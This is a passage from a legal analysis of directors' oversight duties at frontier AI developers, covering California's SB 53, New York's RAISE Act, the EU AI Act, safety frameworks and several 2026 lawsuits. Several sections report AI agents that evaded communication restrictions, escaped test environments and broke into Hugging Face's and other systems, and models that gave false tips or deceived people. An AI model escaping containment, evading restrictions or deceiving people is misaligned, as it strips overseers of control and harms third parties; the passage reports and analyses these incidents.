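Some case law suggests that danger to life deserves special treatment even where no statute applies. In *Marchand*, Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had dealt with food regulators in the ordinary course of business. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not show any effort by the board itself to monitor whether the ice cream was safe. Boeing's regulator had approved the 737 MAX before the two crashes, but this did not protect the directors from an oversight claim in 2021. A plaintiff could reasonably read both cases to mean that directors must try to find out whether their company's main product kills people, whatever regulators require.

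In the SolarWinds decision, Glasscock read these cases more narrowly. He described *Marchand* as a case about monitoring compliance with food safety rules, and the first Boeing case as one about compliance with aviation rules. Both industries have had detailed safety regulation for decades, so neither court had to say what directors would owe without it.

The broader reading seems closer to what the *Marchand* court wrote, since the court faulted the board for not monitoring food safety "performance". But even on that reading, directors have a duty to look for dangers, and it is much less clear that they have a duty to stop when they find one. Three hypothetical boards, in a state with no AI statutes, show the difference:

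- **The first board never asks** whether its models could help someone make a pathogen. A stockholder could argue under *Marchand* that it made no effort to oversee the most important danger in its business. This is the plaintiff's best case without a statute.
- **The second board asks and goes ahead.** It reads a report that puts the danger at one in four, questions the staff for an afternoon, pays for a better filter and approves the release. It has plainly overseen the risk, and *Citigroup* would probably protect the decision.
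- **The third board asks and ignores the answer.** The head of safety says the filter does not work and that people will probably die. The directors approve the release without discussion because a customer is waiting.

The third case is the hardest. The directors broke no AI statute and would say they made a commercial decision. A plaintiff would reply that the directors knew they had to consider such a warning and chose not to, which fits the definition of bad faith as failing to act "in the face of a known duty to act". I think the plaintiff has the better argument, but no court has decided such a case.

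In the 2026 Boeing case, Zurn cited an "extreme hypothetical" from another judge, Glasscock. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics suggests that an AI application might be that hypothetical, given how extreme some of the risks are. But Glasscock's hypothetical involved "bad faith actions of directors", so a great danger would not be enough by itself to match it.

AI might nevertheless be a better case for plaintiffs than cybersecurity in one respect. Glasscock doubted that a crime by outsiders was closely enough connected to the board, since SolarWinds was itself a victim. A developer whose model helped a terrorist could make a similar argument. But if a model escaped its developer's control and caused deaths by itself, there would be no criminal to blame, and the harm would come directly from something the company built.

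A plaintiff might also dispute the second step of the argument, that the work is lawful, because general criminal statutes apply to AI companies too. Delaware makes it a crime to recklessly create a substantial risk of death to another person, and defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A one-in-four chance of mass death is substantial. But prosecutors rarely use such laws against manufacturers, and when Indiana tried Ford for reckless homicide over the Pinto's fuel tank, the jury acquitted the company in 1980. An AI company's directors would probably argue that the risk they took was justifiable.

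### "It is safer if we build it"

Amodei and others argue that powerful AI is coming whatever their own companies do, and that the world is safer if careful developers are among those building it. A director who sincerely believes this would see approving dangerous work as a way to reduce the overall danger.

Suppose two directors of an AI developer, Adams and Baker, both think there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if the company continues its work. Adams thinks the chance would rise to 25% if it stopped, because its safety research helps everyone and its example puts pressure on rivals. Baker thinks the chance would fall to 15% if it stopped, because the company's progress makes rivals hurry. Both vote to continue, Adams to reduce the risk and Baker for the revenue.

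If an interviewer asked Adams and Baker how likely extinction is, both would say 20%. But Adams thinks her vote lowers the risk by five percentage points, and Baker thinks his raises it by five. The defence depends on how the company changes the risk, so no executive's estimate of the total risk can prove or disprove the defence.

At an ordinary corporation, probably neither director would be liable. Baker's vote is more disturbing, but he was pursuing lawful profit for the company, which is what its stockholders elected him to do. A court would not examine whether Adams's numbers were right. Chandler quoted Chancellor Allen's view, from the original *Caremark* decision, that directors are not liable even for a decision that a judge considers "stupid" or "egregious", if they used a rational process or acted in a good-faith effort to advance the company's interests. Because a board needs no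 special justification for lawful work, the defence matters less to an oversight claim than its prominence in public debate suggests.

Where a board does need a defence, this one is only an argument for building AI at all, while most oversight claims would be about a particular step. Suppose a pathogen test takes two weeks and the nearest rival is three months behind. Adams's five points may justify staying in the race, but the company would still be ahead after running the test. If she knew that her duty required the test, her belief that the company makes the world safer would not explain why she allowed the release without it.

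The defence fails completely when a director knowingly breaks a statute. Blankenship also claimed that his way was safer than the government's. Strine answered that directors who dislike a law can lobby to change it, but must try in good faith to comply until it changes. The same reasoning would apply to a director of an AI company who knowingly broke a reporting law because she thought the delay from complying would help a more reckless rival.

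### Telling the two directors apart

If motive became important at trial, the most direct evidence for distinguishing Adams from Baker would be a written comparison, made before the vote, of the risk with and without the company. A board that often discussed the total risk but never asked what difference its own work made would find it hard to show that it continued because of that difference.

Each director's response to news would also be revealing. If a careful rival took the lead, or the main developers agreed to slow down together, Adams would have less reason to continue and ought to reconsider. Baker would not need to, because the revenue would be just as attractive. A plaintiff could look for times when the facts behind the public argument changed and see whether anyone on the board noticed.

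Spending is another test of Adams's explanation. She believes that the company reduces risk through its safety research and its example, so she should resist weakening either. If she voted to move half the safety staff to a new product just before a share sale, her explanation would be less believable. Private messages about revenue would also count against her, though not decisively, since a person can want the money and also believe that she is making the world safer. Many directors of these companies hold very valuable shares, and even they may be unable to say which reason moved them.

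A public benefit purpose makes Baker's position worse. At an ordinary corporation he may pursue profit within the law. At Anthropic, Delaware's public benefit statute would also require him to weigh the interests of outsiders and the company's stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A director who believes that the company is making a catastrophe more likely and gives this no weight has not done the balancing the statute requires.

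But the statute also protects the director. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, his failure to balance these interests does not count as bad faith for exculpation if he had no conflict of interest. Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty, though at a listed company $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Stockholders who sue might win a court order about a future decision, but they would rarely win damages for a past one.

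OpenAI has a stricter rule. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. If Baker sat on that board, knew the rule and voted on a safety question for the sake of revenue, he would have knowingly done what his company had agreed its directors would not do. This comes much closer to showing that he knew he was breaching a duty than anything he might say about extinction.

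### What the AI statutes require

Statutes can supply the premise more simply, by listing steps a developer must take. The most important for American developers is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

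A large developer must:

- **Write and publish a safety framework**, and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it decides whether to release a model.
- **Assess catastrophic risks** under that framework and publish summaries of the results when it releases a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that companies can do this in the model documentation they already publish.
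- **Report on models it uses internally.** The state's Office of Emergency Services must receive summaries of any risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.
- **Report critical safety incidents** within 15 days, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **Avoid materially false or misleading statements** about catastrophic risk from its models or about its compliance with the framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

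The state's attorney general enforces these duties. Legislators reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. The fine is trivial for these companies, but the duty matters more to an oversight claim. Before SB 53, a director could let a risk assessment lapse and call it a business decision. Now a director who knows that the law requires the assessment, and knowingly lets the company skip it, is in the position that Strine described in *Massey*.

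SB 53 does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model. A board could read an assessment that puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, publish an accurate summary, follow its framework and release the model without breaking the law. The incident rules are also narrow. According to the same committee analysis, legislators limited several categories to events that cause harm. The four Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests injured nobody, so the company probably did not have to report the break-ins as critical safety incidents.

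The ban on misleading statements also has limited relevance to executives' warnings. It covers catastrophic risk from the developer's own models, and Amodei's 25% was about AI in general. A sincere and reasonable estimate would be exempt anyway. The company would face greater legal risk if it publicly reported that the risk from a model was negligible while its directors were reading an internal assessment that the risk was serious.

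New York and the European Union have similar laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The EU's AI Act imposes duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
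| Main safety duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Evaluate models, and assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

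The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that rule, a director who believed a release was unreasonably dangerous would also have believed it was illegal. The amended act dropped the prohibition, so directors in New York, as in California, can believe a model is very dangerous without believing that releasing it is illegal.

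The EU's law goes further than either state's because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe their approach to them. A Delaware company that offers its models in Europe has to obey it, and a stockholder could argue that knowingly breaking it is as disloyal as knowingly breaking American law. *Caremark*, *Massey* and the Regions case all concerned American law, so a court hearing an AI case would have to extend their reasoning to EU law for the first time.

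Federal law could displace the state statutes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 binds developers unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. Congress was still debating federal rules in the autumn of 2026. According to DLA Piper (2025), SB 53 also lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty in certain circumstances by following federal reporting rules.

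A board would be unwise to ignore SB 53 because federal law might pre-empt it. Directors who had received honest legal advice that the law was invalid would have a good answer to an accusation of bad faith, but directors who only hoped that Congress would abolish it would not. If Congress did override the law, a developer that later broke its own framework would be breaking only a promise, unless the federal statute imposed a similar duty.

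### When breaking a safety framework breaks the law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks years before any law required them. A company that broke its framework then might have misled customers or investors, but the framework itself was not binding law. SB 53 now requires large developers to "comply with" the frameworks they publish. Voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord of September 2026 are still not binding law.

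Suppose a developer's framework says that it will not release a model until its filter blocks at least 95% of test requests about pathogens. The filter blocks 160 of 200, or 80%. The board has several options:

- **Wait until the filter passes.** This complies with the framework and the law.
- **Release the model anyway.** The company has broken its framework and therefore SB 53. If it also publishes a report saying that it followed the framework, it has probably broken the ban on misleading statements.
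- **Lower the threshold to 75% and then release.** This is probably lawful. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it does not require the company to wait for public reaction before releasing the model. A false justification could still be a misleading statement.

The wording of the framework matters as much as the board's choice. If the company had written that it "aims" to block 95% of requests, or that it will "consider" the result before release, an 80% score would not clearly put it in breach. So a cautious company that makes firm, measurable promises takes on more legal risk than a careless one that makes vague promises, although SB 53 requires both to address the same subjects.

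If the company breaks the framework, it breaches SB 53, but that does not automatically mean its directors acted in bad faith. A stockholder must also show that the directors knew of the breach. According to Morris James' *Kandell v. NIV* (2017), a summary of another Delaware decision, a court may find a knowing violation where the law is clear and the board is well aware of the illegal practice. The duty to comply with a published framework and a firm 95% threshold are both clear, so the main dispute would be over whether the directors had seen the score.

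Stanford Law School's analysis makes a similar distinction about knowledge of the law. A board whose lawyers never told it about SB 53 has a governance problem, whereas one that heard about the duty and ignored it has a "bad faith problem". The analysis cautions that a missed report to the state does not by itself establish bad faith, because staff may have misunderstood the deadline or the directors may have believed that someone had sent the report.

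With a statute and a firm framework, the plaintiff can replace the argument about danger with a better one:

1. The director knew that the framework forbade release until the filter blocked 95% of test requests.
2. The director knew that the law required the company to follow its framework.
3. The director knew that the filter had blocked only 80%.
4. The director voted to release the model without changing the framework.

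These facts support a finding that the director knowingly caused the company to break the law. None of them is an estimate of the risk of extinction, and they would support the same finding equally well against a director who thought the chance of catastrophe was zero.

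## Why the company must first be harmed, and the lawsuits that do not wait

Suppose no customer ever makes a pathogen with the model that the director released with a failing filter. She has still knowingly caused her company to break the law, but a stockholder who sued her could recover little beyond any fine, because a derivative suit seeks repayment of what a director's misconduct cost the company.

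There is therefore little reason to sue after a near miss, and nobody could sue after human extinction. After a serious accident that the company survives, stockholders can bring the kind of claim that Boeing's and Regions Bank's stockholders brought. If the accident bankrupts the company, the claim passes to the bankruptcy estate, and a trustee can pursue it for the creditors, who may include the victims. The trustee does not need the old board's permission and so does not have to show demand futility, but the stockholders would probably receive nothing.

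An oversight claim can therefore discourage the worst outcome only indirectly, by punishing neglect that has already caused a smaller disaster. Any realistic case would follow an accident that was expensive but that the company and the courts survived.

### The July 2026 incident as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking abilities. Hetzscholdt (2026) recounts in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that the models, working as autonomous agents, found ways to communicate with one another despite restrictions meant to prevent it. They exploited security flaws to reach the internet and broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI acknowledged the incident, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, investigated parts of it. The Irreplaceable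 Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs allege that hundreds of agents escaped and that OpenAI found out only days later.

To sue OpenAI's directors over this, a stockholder would first have to show what it cost OpenAI. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI paid Hugging Face $30 million, spent $20 million on investigators and lawyers, and paid $50 million in fines. OpenAI's loss would be $100 million. Any harm to Hugging Face that OpenAI never paid for would not count, because the stockholder would be suing on OpenAI's behalf.

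The stockholder might also want to include the cost of a pause. OpenAI said it had stopped training its most capable models after Florida asked a court in September to restrict its work, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A long pause could cost far more than $100 million. But what an untrained model would have earned is hard to estimate, and the directors would answer that pausing was a sensible precaution.

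The stockholder must then connect the loss to something the directors did or knowingly failed to do. Suppose the head of security had told the board in May about a flaw in the test environment that would take two weeks and $2 million to repair, and the directors knowingly left it unrepaired to keep a release on schedule. If the agents escaped through that flaw, the directors' decision cost OpenAI $98 million, which is the $100 million loss minus the $2 million saved on the repair. If the agents escaped through another flaw that nobody knew about, the repair would not have prevented the loss, and the claim for the $100 million would fail even though the directors had acted in bad faith.

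The calculation would be different if the head of security had asked for an alarm. An alarm would not have kept the agents in, but it might have alerted staff within an hour instead of days. The directors would then be responsible only for the damage done after the first hour, and the stockholder would need technical records to separate that damage from the rest.

Earlier talk of extinction would add little to a plaintiff's case. Neither Sam Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world nor the 2023 statement on extinction implied that OpenAI's test environments were insecure. Both would therefore fail the similarity requirement in *Boeing*, even if a plaintiff argued that executives had warned of losing control of AI and that OpenAI lost control of some in July.

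The July incident would be a much better warning if something similar happened again. If OpenAI's agents escaped another test in 2027 and shut down a hospital's computers, the directors could hardly deny having heard of the first escape, and they would have learned from the investigations how it happened. The dispute would be over their response, and the pause in training would help the defence.

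### Who held the stock, and when

In Delaware, stockholders can bring a derivative suit only if they owned shares at the time of the wrong or inherited them from someone who did, and they must keep the shares while the suit continues. The relevant wrong is the board's misconduct, which may come well before the accident. In the example, someone who held OpenAI shares in May could sue over the neglected flaw. Someone who bought in June would have to argue that the neglect was still going on, which courts accept only in narrow circumstances.

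OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly in July 2026. Shareholders included the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors), Microsoft, SoftBank, other investors and staff. The large investors have business reasons to stay on good terms with the company. An employee who held only options would not qualify as a plaintiff, because an option is only a right to buy shares. The most likely plaintiff might be a former employee who kept some stock.

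The same rule limits investors who bought Anthropic's shares in its public offering. The prospectus disclosed that four models had broken into other organisations' systems. Those investors could bring a derivative suit over the board's conduct after they bought their shares, but not over anything it had neglected before then. If the prospectus had misled them, their remedy would be a securities claim.

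Other rules can stop a stockholder from suing even if they held stock at the right time. Delaware courts generally expect such suits within three years, although they allow more time if the defendants concealed the wrong. A merger can end a stockholder's right to sue, as the sale of Massey Energy did. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets listed companies bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than 3% of the shares. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% of the shares would be worth $30 billion.

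### What directors could pay

Even a stockholder who won might recover only a small part of the loss. Suppose a developer pays out $50 billion after an accident, and a court holds all nine of its directors responsible. They have $400 million of insurance between them and personal fortunes averaging $50 million, so they could pay at most $850 million, or 1.7% of the loss. They could pay no more if the loss were $500 billion, so the threat of damages gives them no extra reason to avoid the larger accident. A few directors are exceptions. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who sit on Alphabet's board, could pay many billions.

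Insurance also affects how these cases end. The company cannot reimburse its directors, since it would be funding a payment to itself, so they depend on insurers. Their policies typically exclude deliberate dishonesty, but only once a court has made a final finding of it. A director who settles stays covered, while one who loses at trial may have to pay personally. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to settle before a judge rules on bad faith, which helps explain why such rulings are rare.

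The insurance shortage that Anthropic described in its S-1 is a separate problem, because it concerns what the company itself would owe victims. If the company cannot get insurance for those debts or pay them in full, the victims bear part of the cost of a catastrophe, and the company has less financial reason to prevent it.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks in advance, since nobody can collect damages after an extinction and no developer could pay for a disaster that killed millions. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals a danger of something much worse, the victim's lawsuit would include punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened.

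The July incident can illustrate this, again with invented figures. Hugging Face sues and proves $30 million of damage. Experts persuade the court that when OpenAI ran the tests, there was a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $100 million, so OpenAI would owe a total of $130 million. If experts thought the same danger would typically produce four such incidents, the court might instead add $25 million to the damages for each one.

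Weil would put more of the charge on incidents whose prevention would also have made the catastrophe less likely. Unlike a chatbot libelling someone, an escape from a test environment is a good candidate, because stronger containment guards against both small and large escapes. Weil's own example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. The deception reveals that the developers failed to give the system the goals they intended, before it can cause a catastrophe.

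Courts ordinarily award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similarly serious misconduct. Weil would drop this requirement, because even a careful company can create a risk it could never pay for. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's actual loss will be constitutional. In the example, the $100 million charge is just over three times Hugging Face's loss. But if the chance of catastrophe had been 1 in 1,000, the charge would have been $10 billion, more than 300 times the loss.

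The gap between those two awards depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. The court would be trying to work out the size of the risk, so an executive's estimate would be useful here in a way it is not in an oversight claim. But Dario Amodei's 25% would be a poor basis for a calculation, because it was not an estimate of the chance that one test would go wrong.

The company, not its directors, would pay the punitive damages Weil proposes. But those damages would turn an accident that otherwise cost the company little into a large corporate loss. A stockholder could then ask whether the directors had ignored a warning about the accident.

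### Warnings offered as proof of the danger

Other plaintiffs have not waited for a company to be harmed. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or releasing systems more capable than the best they had that day, and to stop AI systems from autonomously doing research on more capable AI.

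The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek court orders against unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they object to five practices:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing human-level or superhuman AI
- releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks
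- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or use of property.

The statute does not require proof that a company intended harm. The nonprofits still allege that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". Such knowledge makes the conduct look worse and may help with the nuisance theory, but the nonprofits do not have to show what each director thought. They also do not need a corporate loss or a stockholder plaintiff, because they are suing the companies themselves.

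The plaintiffs in this suit want the judge to accept the executives' warnings as true, whereas an oversight claim would use them to show what the board knew. After quoting the companies on the dangers, the plaintiffs write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." A forecast is more relevant to their request for an injunction than to a claim for damages, because a judge deciding whether to forbid something has to consider what will probably happen if it continues.

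But general forecasts do not show which company's next model would cause the harm, or that a freeze on five American companies would prevent it. The plaintiffs' examples of actual misconduct are more specific. Besides the July incident, they cite an Anthropic model that gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government health database. Those events support an order to contain the agents better, but the plaintiffs still need the forecasts to justify an order against every more capable system.

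Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but thinks the injunction will be much harder to win. He objects that the plaintiffs assume people can't control AI systems because they don't fully understand them. Aircraft and medicines are not fully predictable either, and governments allow them because people can test, limit and monitor the risks. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* also found lawyers cautious about whether anyone could sue before a disaster.

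The nonprofits must also show that the companies have already cost them money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms AI could cause, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this loss may be easier to prove than the need for a freeze.

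Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. None of them had filed an answer by 13 November, and no court had ruled.

### Warnings set against reassurances

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants court orders, damages, the company's improper profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the penalties could reach $10 billion.

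The required state of mind varies by count. Strict liability requires none, negligence requires only carelessness, and fraud requires a knowing or reckless falsehood. Florida's trade practices statute allows civil penalties if the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. None of these counts requires the state to prove that a director knowingly neglected a duty to the company.

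The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's assurances about safety with the harm ChatGPT has allegedly done to children, suicidal users and victims of shootings. It alleges that OpenAI pursued the AI race "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". A warning can be useful here because it contradicts the company's assurances. If a company advertises a product as safe for teenagers while its leaders believe it is not, their belief helps to show that the advertisement is false.

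But the belief has to concern the same danger. An executive can think that superintelligence may kill everyone and sincerely believe that today's chatbot is safe for a fifteen-year-old. An internal report about teenagers harming themselves would contradict the advertisement much more directly than a warning about extinction. OpenAI could also argue that it hardly concealed the risk of extinction, since its chief executive talks about it openly, though this would not answer parents who were misled about a different risk.

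Florida is also trying to hold Altman personally liable. Its lawyers allege that he took part in the decisions, chose which ChatGPT features to release, and showed "utter disregard for the risk to human life". Those allegations concern his own conduct toward the public, so the state does not have to prove what other directors knew or persuade a court to take control of a claim from the board.

The extinction warnings became more prominent on 28 September, when Florida asked for a temporary order. *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (Slashdot, 2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing its "reckless, unacceptably risky product" without safeguards approved by a third party. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion also cites the Hugging Face break-in, an attack on the coding service RubyGems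 and attempts to hack US government websites.

Florida's lawyers used the companies' appeals for restraint against them. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the lawyers wrote, comparing OpenAI and Altman to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so he could not steer toward the Sirens. Uthmeier said that if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down, he could join the request.

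OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. He said OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". His second point answers the comparison with Odysseus, because a company can sincerely want a rule that binds all its rivals and still oppose an order that binds only itself. The reply also gives the judge a reason to think an order unnecessary while the pause lasts.

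OpenAI had moved the suit to federal court, but a judge there sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The request for a temporary order was still pending on 13 November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values.

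Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit that makes the opposite accusation. It alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. A chief executive who publicly urges rivals to slow down together may therefore be giving evidence to both sets of plaintiffs.

### A trial that kept extinction out

Of these cases, only Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and Altman has reached a verdict. Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI as a nonprofit, alleged that its leaders had betrayed its charitable mission by turning it into a profit-making business. OpenAI answered that Musk had supported a for-profit structure himself and was now trying to hurt a competitor. In May 2026 the jury rejected the $150 billion claim (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

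Musk said he had backed OpenAI to develop AI safely, so the technology's dangers were part of his account. He called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, as an expert witness. OpenAI tried to have Russell's evidence excluded, and the judge cut off testimony about human extinction. The jurors had to decide what OpenAI's leaders owed Musk and the charity, and knowing whether AI might kill everyone would not have helped them decide. Their verdict is not evidence that the warnings were false, because nobody asked them to judge the warnings.

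Private writing about money was more useful. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had to read to the jury from his diary, in which he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company and wrote, "Making the money for us sounds great and all." The diary bore directly on the accusation because it recorded what he wanted while he was making the disputed decision.

In an oversight claim over a skipped test, a plaintiff would have a better argument for introducing an executive's warning as evidence if the warning was about the danger the test was meant to detect.

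### An oversight claim about copyright

The day before the nonprofits sued, Phil Rosen, an Alphabet stockholder, filed a derivative suit in California federal court against 13 of the company's directors and officers, including Sundar Pichai, Page and Brin. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai* (2026), he accuses them of an "unlawful business strategy" of training AI on pirated works and collecting people's voiceprints without the consent that Illinois law requires. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes the suit as a case about ignored warnings.

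Rosen's reported allegations concern copyright and biometric law, not extinction. Those areas supply most of what an oversight claim over catastrophic risk would currently lack, starting with law already in force. Rosen can also cite earlier suits against Google over the same practices, which he says put the directors on notice, and financial losses, including a $100 million settlement that he says Google paid in an earlier biometric case.

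Rosen still has to prove bad faith to win damages for breach of the duty of oversight. He alleges that the defendants followed an "ask forgiveness not approval" approach when they could have used lawful data. They may answer that courts were still working out when a company may train AI on copyrighted works, and that directors who honestly thought the practice lawful did not knowingly break the law. This defence would be weaker for pirated copies than for works the company obtained legally.

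Rosen must also show that the board cannot decide impartially whether to sue. Page and Brin together hold 52.7% of Alphabet's votes, and Rosen could argue that other directors depend on them. But the Facebook decision of 2021 suggests that he will also need facts about particular directors. Rosen has added a claim that the directors misled stockholders in documents sent before a vote. For that claim, federal courts often require only carelessness, which is easier to prove than knowing disregard. The defendants had filed no response by 13 November.

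An Apple stockholder had brought a similar case earlier in 2026, alleging that Apple's leaders knowingly used copyrighted material and knew that it could lead to litigation, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. By early December 2026, no one appears to have brought an oversight claim over loss of control. In June, Akerman lawyers wrote in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that they knew of no final Delaware decision that applied *Caremark* to a failure of AI governance.

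### The suits compared

| Suit | Main claim | State of mind to prove | Remedy sought | Latest known status | Role of leaders' warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* | Unfair competition, partly through public nuisance | No intent to harm | An order freezing more capable AI | Filed 12 November 2026; no ruling by the next day | Admissions that the danger is real |
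| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud and nuisance | None for strict liability; a knowing or reckless falsehood for fraud | Penalties, damages, improper profits and court orders | Request for a temporary order pending on 13 November 2026 | Evidence of knowledge, and support for restrictions |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Betrayal of a charitable mission | None about AI's dangers | $150 billion | Jury rejected it in May 2026 | Background, which the judge cut short |
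| *Rosen v. Pichai* | Breach of duty to Alphabet, and misleading stockholders | Bad faith for oversight; often carelessness for misleading stockholders | Money for Alphabet and governance changes | Filed 11 November 2026; no response by 13 November | None reported |

A stockholder who later brings an oversight claim could benefit from the other suits even if their plaintiffs lose, because those suits can bring out the particular facts that the stockholder must plead. Florida's lawyers quoted Brockman's diary in their complaint two weeks after the verdict in Musk's case. If Florida won large penalties, OpenAI would also have suffered the loss that an oversight claim requires.

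The complaints might also serve as warnings to the boards. The nonprofits' general criticism of five companies is closer to the senators' letter in the Regions case than to the bank lawyer's detailed complaint, but their accounts of particular break-ins give each board something specific to investigate.

Letters from regulators could be even more useful. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. A demand for documents is not an accusation of breaking the law, so it might not be a red flag by itself. But if a director saw the demand, learned which incidents it covered and never asked what staff had done to prevent another, that director would be harder to defend after the next incident.

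## Whether legal exposure silences frank talk

Lawyers for the nonprofits and for Florida have quoted AI executives against their own companies. A company lawyer who read those complaints might well advise the chief executive to stop talking about extinction, because admitting knowledge of a danger could make the company easier to sue. Lawyers call this kind of deterrence a chilling effect. It would be harmful here because many of the people who best understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them.

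### Saying less, writing less and learning less

A cautious lawyer might discourage frank interviews, and might also tell staff to write less down or tell the company not to run a test whose result could look bad in court. Skipping the test does the most damage because it leaves nobody with a result to act on, whereas a chief executive who keeps quiet can still act on what he knows.

An invented example shows why a company might prefer not to know. A developer suspects a flaw with a 10% chance of causing an accident, for which it would owe the victims $100 million, so the expected cost is $10 million. A $1 million study would find a repair that removes the danger, and the repair is equally likely to cost $1 million or $30 million.

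- If juries pay no attention to the study, the company commissions it. It makes the repair if that turns out to be cheap and otherwise lives with the risk. Its expected cost is $6.5 million, which is less than $10 million.
- If juries award $500 million against a company that knew of the flaw and left it, the company would have to make even the $30 million repair. Commissioning the study now has an expected cost of $16.5 million, so the company does better not to look, and it never finds the cheap repair.
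- If juries also award $300 million against a company that suspected a flaw and refused to look, ignorance costs $30 million and the study is worth commissioning again.

The no-system branch of oversight law already penalises directors, though not the company, for refusing to look for risks. Keeping thin records also exposes directors, because a judge may hold the gaps against them, as Zurn did in the first Boeing case. Even if executives stay silent in public, test results and emails remain, and former employees can testify about what they saw.

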